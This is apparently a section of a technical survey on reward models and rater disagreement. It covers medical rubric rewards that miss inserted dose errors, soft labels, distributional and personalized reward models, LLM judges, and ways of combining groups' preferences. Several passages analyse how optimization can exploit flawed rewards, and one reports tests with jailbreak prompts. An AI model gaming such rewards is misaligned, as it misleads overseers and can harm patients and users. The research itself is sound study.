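A reward can also fail to penalize faults that experts readily agree on. Developers increasingly score answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and some use the scores as rewards in training. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether three medical rubric benchmarks detect clinical errors. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert a single error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. One altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and scored about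 the same as the original.

A tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks. The summary score is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, with each tie counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. HealthBench had the highest score, 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. On HealthBench, the rubric favored the original answer in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error.

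Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench answers with inserted errors, two reviewers to each answer, and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. Agreement depended on the type of error, but it didn't predict which errors the rubrics detected. Reviewers agreed unanimously that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds mattered, yet these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least often.

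The main reason seems to be that rubrics don't cover every possible error. A criterion catches a wrong dose only if it mentions the right one, and whoever writes the rubric can't foresee every number an answer might contain. Criteria written for one question did better than general ones such as "is medically accurate" (0.61 compared with 0.54). Checking claims against web search found many of the errors the rubrics missed, but it also flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers.

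Farrow and colleagues found that these rubrics could be exploited, but they didn't train a system on them to test whether this happens. Such a system would lose no reward for getting a dose wrong, and might gain some if a confident figure helped it satisfy another criterion. Agreement among clinicians doesn't prevent this if the reward leaves out their shared judgement.

### High or low agreement, right or wrong majority

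A developer who knows only the agreement rate could be in any of four situations. In the table, the majority is "wrong" if most raters favor a feature that doesn't make an output better, even if they choose correctly on most ordinary pairs.

| Agreement | Majority | Accuracy on held-out labels | Under optimization | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | High | Quality rises, then falls as the model's own mistakes take over | Later decline |
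| Low | Right | Lower on single labels, possibly high on majority labels | Lower peak and probably an earlier decline | Errors average out |
| High | Wrong | High | Quality can fall from the start wherever the bias pays | Bias learned more precisely |
| Low | Wrong | Lower on single labels | Noise hides the bias at first, but training can still exploit it | Bias becomes clearer to the model |

When the majority is right, higher agreement means cleaner labels, and experiments with gold models suggest that cleaner labels allow more optimization before quality falls. The amount of data and the size of the reward model also matter, so a domain with 75% agreement and many labels could be safer than one with 90% agreement and few.

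When the majority is wrong, high agreement is more dangerous than low agreement because every routine check looks good. Low agreement gives the developer a reason to look at the disputed pairs, where dissent from raters who don't share the bias may reveal it. But low agreement offers little protection if all the raters share the bias and disagree only because of random error. Collecting more labels then does harm, since the errors cancel out and the bias remains.

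The agreement rate can't show whether the majority is right. Finding out requires evidence the raters didn't have, such as a second camera angle, the tests a program must pass, or a clinician's check of the dose. The evidence also has to cover outputs produced after optimization, because the starting system may hardly ever produce the ones that the reward model overrates most.

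## Reward models that represent disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, so it can represent disagreement about two outputs only by giving them similar scores, which in practice it often doesn't do.

### Ordinary reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. Some models learned from the majority choice and others from every rater's label. The models scored contested responses nearly as far apart as responses that raters agreed about. One model, trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed on average by 1.57 when raters agreed on the winner, by 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and by 0.86 when most raters saw a tie.

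The researchers tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They used ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a pair with strong disagreement has a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5, but their own models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and two large public reward models scored 0.400 and 0.494. Training on every label made the Bradley–Terry model less decisive on both ties and pairs where raters agreed, but on MultiPref it lowered the AUC from 0.458 to 0.438.

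The scores probably fell below 0.5 because people disagree most strongly about responses that differ a lot, such as a refusal and a full answer. A reward model can easily distinguish such responses, so it often gives them very different rewards.

### Soft labels and sets of reward models

The simplest change is to keep the vote share, called a soft label, instead of the majority choice. If a share p of raters prefers A, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair becomes

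loss = −p log logistic(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log(1 − logistic(r_A − r_B))

The model still outputs one score per response, but a split vote now pulls the two scores together. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft and majority labels on MultiPref, using the same 3-billion-parameter model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, soft labels gave 59.3% accuracy and majority labels 57.1%. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. The model trained on majority labels was so overconfident that its error was higher than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. On RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner, majority labels did better (75.9% against 71.7%).

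Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent a split vote with several weighted reward models. If 30% of raters prefer B to A, models with 30% of the total weight should score B higher. They train the models one at a time, fitting each new model to the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones missed and then refitting the weights. Each finished model represents one consistent set of preferences, so a developer could train a separate system on each.

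On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice. That is a weak baseline, because such a model in effect predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. In MultiPref, the average majority was only 63%, so predicting an even split for every pair would also have beaten this baseline.

Vote shares also can't show whether the same raters hold two preferences. Suppose half of the raters prefer the shorter answer in one pair, and half prefer the more formal answer in another. These could be the same people or different people. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any set of models that fits the votes.

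### A mean and a variance for each output

A reward model can also predict how much raters' opinions of an output vary. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed a model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats a rater's score as a draw from that bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

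where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the means are equal, the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are, so the winners alone can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from a pair that divides people.

Zhang and colleagues added the strength of each preference. The difference between two normal scores is also normal, with

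mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge similar responses alike. During training, it equals the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as "slightly better", and 1.5 or more as "significantly better". The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of raters choosing each label.

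The table shows the predictions for two pairs with equal means and no correlation.

| Label | Both σ = 0.2 | Both σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 14% |
| A slightly better | 4% | 22% |
| Tie | 92% | 28% |
| B slightly better | 4% | 22% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 14% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give 50% for both pairs. With graded labels, the model can learn that only the second pair is contested.

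The results below compare this model with ordinary reward models and with Siththaranjan's version, which learns only from which response won. The last row shows results for a classifier that predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
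| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-variance model with graded labels detected disagreement better than a Bradley–Terry model and was no less accurate. Adding a variance wasn't enough by itself, since the version trained only on which response won was barely more accurate than chance on MultiPref.

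An AUC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. If the warning scores of contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the contested pairs also flags about a third of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged pairs would then be strongly contested, compared with 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

Fang and colleagues point out another difficulty with learning only from winners. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't determine the scale. Zhang's fixed cut-offs settle it. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the chances of exceeding them are q₁ and q₂, then

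σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

For example, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 2 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

These extra labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, not from people. Each response received only one verdict per threshold, so the labels contain no disagreement between raters. With labels from one judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. On PPE-P it was 58.2%, slightly below that model's 59.3%. The extra labels may mostly have added information from the judge about which responses are good.

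### A predicted distribution of ratings

A bell curve has a single peak, so it poorly represents a response that half the raters score 1 and half score 5. The classifier in the last row of the table avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how divisive a response was by multiplying its predicted share of 1s by its predicted share of 5s.

They used this measure on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive, eight were underspecified, and 21 had some responses that complied and others that refused. In those 21 cases, the judge always preferred compliance. The researchers didn't examine a random sample of prompts, so it is unclear how much better the classifier was than choosing prompts at random.

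*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) places no restriction on the shape of the distribution of scores. Like an image generator, its model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an output, in this case a score that fits the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, and their spread is the predicted disagreement.

They compared these scores with repeated human ratings of HelpSteer2 responses. For helpfulness, the model's distribution was on average 0.80 points from the human one, compared with 1.03 for a fixed distribution used for every response. This distance measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For correctness, the model did better than the fixed distribution on this measure but worse on two others. It also predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses that had both high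 and low ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Each response had only a few human ratings, so some of these mismatches may be due to chance.

Disagreement seems especially hard to predict when people hold opposing opinions. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation across items between the variance in ratings that models predicted and the actual variance. The models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, which are the items a developer would most want to find.

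### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between all possible outputs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers an output to another chosen at random.

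Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose this information slightly bothers 80% of students, for whom its value is −1, and has a value of 20 for the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of students prefer an answer without it, so a reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. The comparisons don't record how much each student gains or loses. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

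A model that predicts a mean and variance for each response's score can at least show that hidden context matters. In a test on HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from different instructions, the share of the variation in scores that came from the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The rest was attributed to hidden context. The model had no information about which instructions the raters had followed, but it correctly showed more conflict in the combined data.

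### Models of individual raters

If a dataset records who gave each label, the rater's identity no longer has to be hidden. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives their general objective:

minimize the sum over items i and their raters j of ℓ(y_ij, p(y | h_i, e_j))

Here y_ij is rater j's label for item i, h_i represents the item, e_j represents the rater, and ℓ is an ordinary prediction loss. The model learns both representations, so raters who label items similarly get similar values of e_j.

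*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to rate the toxicity of online comments. Its model predicts how each person in the dataset would label a new comment. The developer then chooses a jury by specifying, for example, how many seats go to women or to Black raters. The system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their labels and combines the results. The model's average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that gives everyone the same prediction. For combined ratings, the error was 0.27 compared with 0.41.

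This approach works only for people in the training data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, extend it to new users. One network reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution for z, a short list of numbers that summarizes the user's tastes. The reward model then scores a response using both the response and z. Training maximizes

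E[log P(label | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second keeps the summary q close to a standard distribution p, which discourages overfitting to a few comparisons. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods, but much of this line of research uses simulated people.

UF-P-2, a common test based on Poddar's work, has only two users. One always prefers the response rated more helpful, the other always prefers the one rated more honest, and both appear in training and testing. PersonalLLM has more users, but each is a weighted mixture of ten reward models. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still relied on such datasets to test personalized reward models.

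Simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes their tastes easy to learn. Suppose there are two types of user and a model has to work out which type a new user is. If users make no errors, a single comparison on which the types differ is enough. If they reverse a random fifth of their choices, one such comparison identifies the type 80% of the time, three 90% and five 94%. If the types differ on only 30% of pairs, collecting five useful comparisons takes about 17 in total.

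Results with real users are mixed. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained a personalized reward model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. On PRISM, the same method reached 65.3%, or 67.5% when it also used information from similar users. Three comparisons seem to be enough for this model to reach its best accuracy, though so few may not reveal a person's less common preferences.

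*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) asked people to make five to 20 comparisons, then chose a text or image for them. Its method beat simpler ones with these real users, as it had with simulated users. By contrast, reward models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers, about the same as strong language-model judges. Trained raters gave those ratings on other people's behalf and agreed only moderately with each other, so the low correlation doesn't show that users' own preferences are equally hard to learn.

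Blair and colleagues point out that personalized models also have more to learn and less data for each pattern than a single reward model, which can learn from everyone's data.

### Language-model judges' uncertainty

Language-model judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not people agree. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that was allowed to call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed, 76.0% of those on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 42.6% of those that most raters called a tie.

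An LLM judge's stated verdict doesn't show how confident the judge was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) therefore looked at the probability a judge gave to each possible score. It compared taking the most likely score with taking the average score, and checked the resulting preferences against the average of people's votes in MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the mean squared error was 0.145 with the most likely score and 0.097 with the average. Always predicting an even split would have given at least 0.156.

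The probabilities therefore contain useful information about people's votes, but this is only indirect evidence that they reflect disagreement. Raters were unanimous on 62% of the pairs, and much of the improvement could come from those pairs, since the average can break the ties that the most likely score often produces.

Asking the judge to reason before answering removed much of its uncertainty. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single responses fell from 0.116 to 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge reasons first, it commits to one line of argument, and its score follows from that argument.

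A judge can also be most uncertain about the same items as people are and still understate how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures the two separately, correlating the judge's uncertainty with people's and comparing the predicted vote shares with the real ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements, rather than relying on whatever uncertainty they happen to express.

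### Which disagreements a model can learn

A more flexible model can't recover information that the labels don't contain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that when anonymous raters must pick a winner and they split evenly, there are at least three possible explanations: every rater may be wavering, the raters may form two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or nobody may have a preference.

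| Explanation of a 50–50 vote | Same choice when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

The response should depend on why raters disagree. More labels help if individual raters waver, and personalization helps if there are two camps. If nobody has a preference, developers can treat the pair as a tie or ask a better question. Repeat judgements identify only the two camps, so developers also need to offer a "no preference" option to tell the other two cases apart.

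In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose the right response only with both kinds of extra data. They had 512 anonymous votes on each pair, plus up to 64 repeat judgements and 64 votes with the extra option. Preference datasets usually have only one to five labels per pair, so a developer would have to make these estimates for groups of similar pairs.

Rater-specific models can reduce the need for repeats. If someone chooses the shorter answer in 18 of 20 different pairs, that is good evidence of a stable preference for brevity. Those choices don't help with a pair that differs in a way they don't cover.

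### Penalizing disputed outputs

If a reward model predicts disagreement, a developer can penalize that disagreement by scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the score that a response should exceed 99% of the time. They tested this method on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

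| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, scored near the bottom of the range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Predicted distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, scored near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

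Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers used it to penalize risky answers. The penalty worked because helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict on exactly those answers. They compared fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a chatbot to exploit the reward model.

Fang and colleagues trained language models against their reward models and judged quality with a larger reward model. In best-of-n sampling, choosing responses by scores from lower in the predicted range gave better responses. During reinforcement learning, quality held up with the reward model that had the extra threshold labels, but fell quickly with the mean-variance model that lacked them and with the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. A variance estimate alone therefore didn't protect against exploitation of the reward model.

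The penalty made much less difference in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average score, which raised best-of-n accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%.

Part of the predicted spread may also reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of mathematics problems on which the scores were least decisive, accuracy on the rest rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. Mathematics problems have right answers, so human taste is unlikely to explain the gain. A spread that mixes the two may be useful for preventing exploitation, since a developer has reason to avoid outputs that the model can't judge, but it is less useful for finding out what people disagree about.

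Penalizing disagreement can also hurt the people it should protect. In the grant example, the information has a high average value, but most students slightly dislike it. A score near the bottom of the range would reflect only their dislike, and the chatbot would leave the grant out. The penalty that helps block harmful answers would also remove anything that a minority needs and most others don't want.

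### Who decides when groups conflict

A system that perfectly predicts every group's preferences still needs a rule for deciding what to do. An ordinary reward model uses Borda count, usually without anyone having chosen it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating them can move the result their way.

Jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging whether comments were toxic. Compared with the dataset's mix of raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Other moderators could have chosen different juries.

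Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the systems that result from a set of reward models. A developer can show users several answers or combine them into one, let each user pick a system, or choose a system at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps the variety of views in the population, but it can give a user an answer that suits someone else. For highly contested or sensitive subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

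Another option is to protect the group that does worst. As Blair and colleagues describe it, MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models and trains a system with an egalitarian objective:

choose the system that maximizes the lowest average reward of any group

Suppose one system gives 80% of users an average reward of 10 and the remaining 20% an average of 2, while another gives the same two groups 7 and 6. The first has the higher overall average, 8.4 against 6.8, but this objective selects the second.

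The rule requires comparing rewards between groups, but preference pairs don't support such comparisons. Random labeling errors shrink the gaps between a group's scores, so a group with noisier labels will seem to gain less from the same improvement, and training may favor it for that reason alone. Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales can also vary greatly between individual users, and used a method that keeps rewards within fixed bounds. Using the same bounds for everyone makes rewards comparable only if we assume that everyone's best and worst outcomes matter equally.

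Which group is worst off also depends on how the developer divides people. A group defined by age or nationality can contain people who disagree sharply, so its average reward can look acceptable while some of them are badly served. Smaller groups would reveal more of these cases but leave less data for learning what each group wants.
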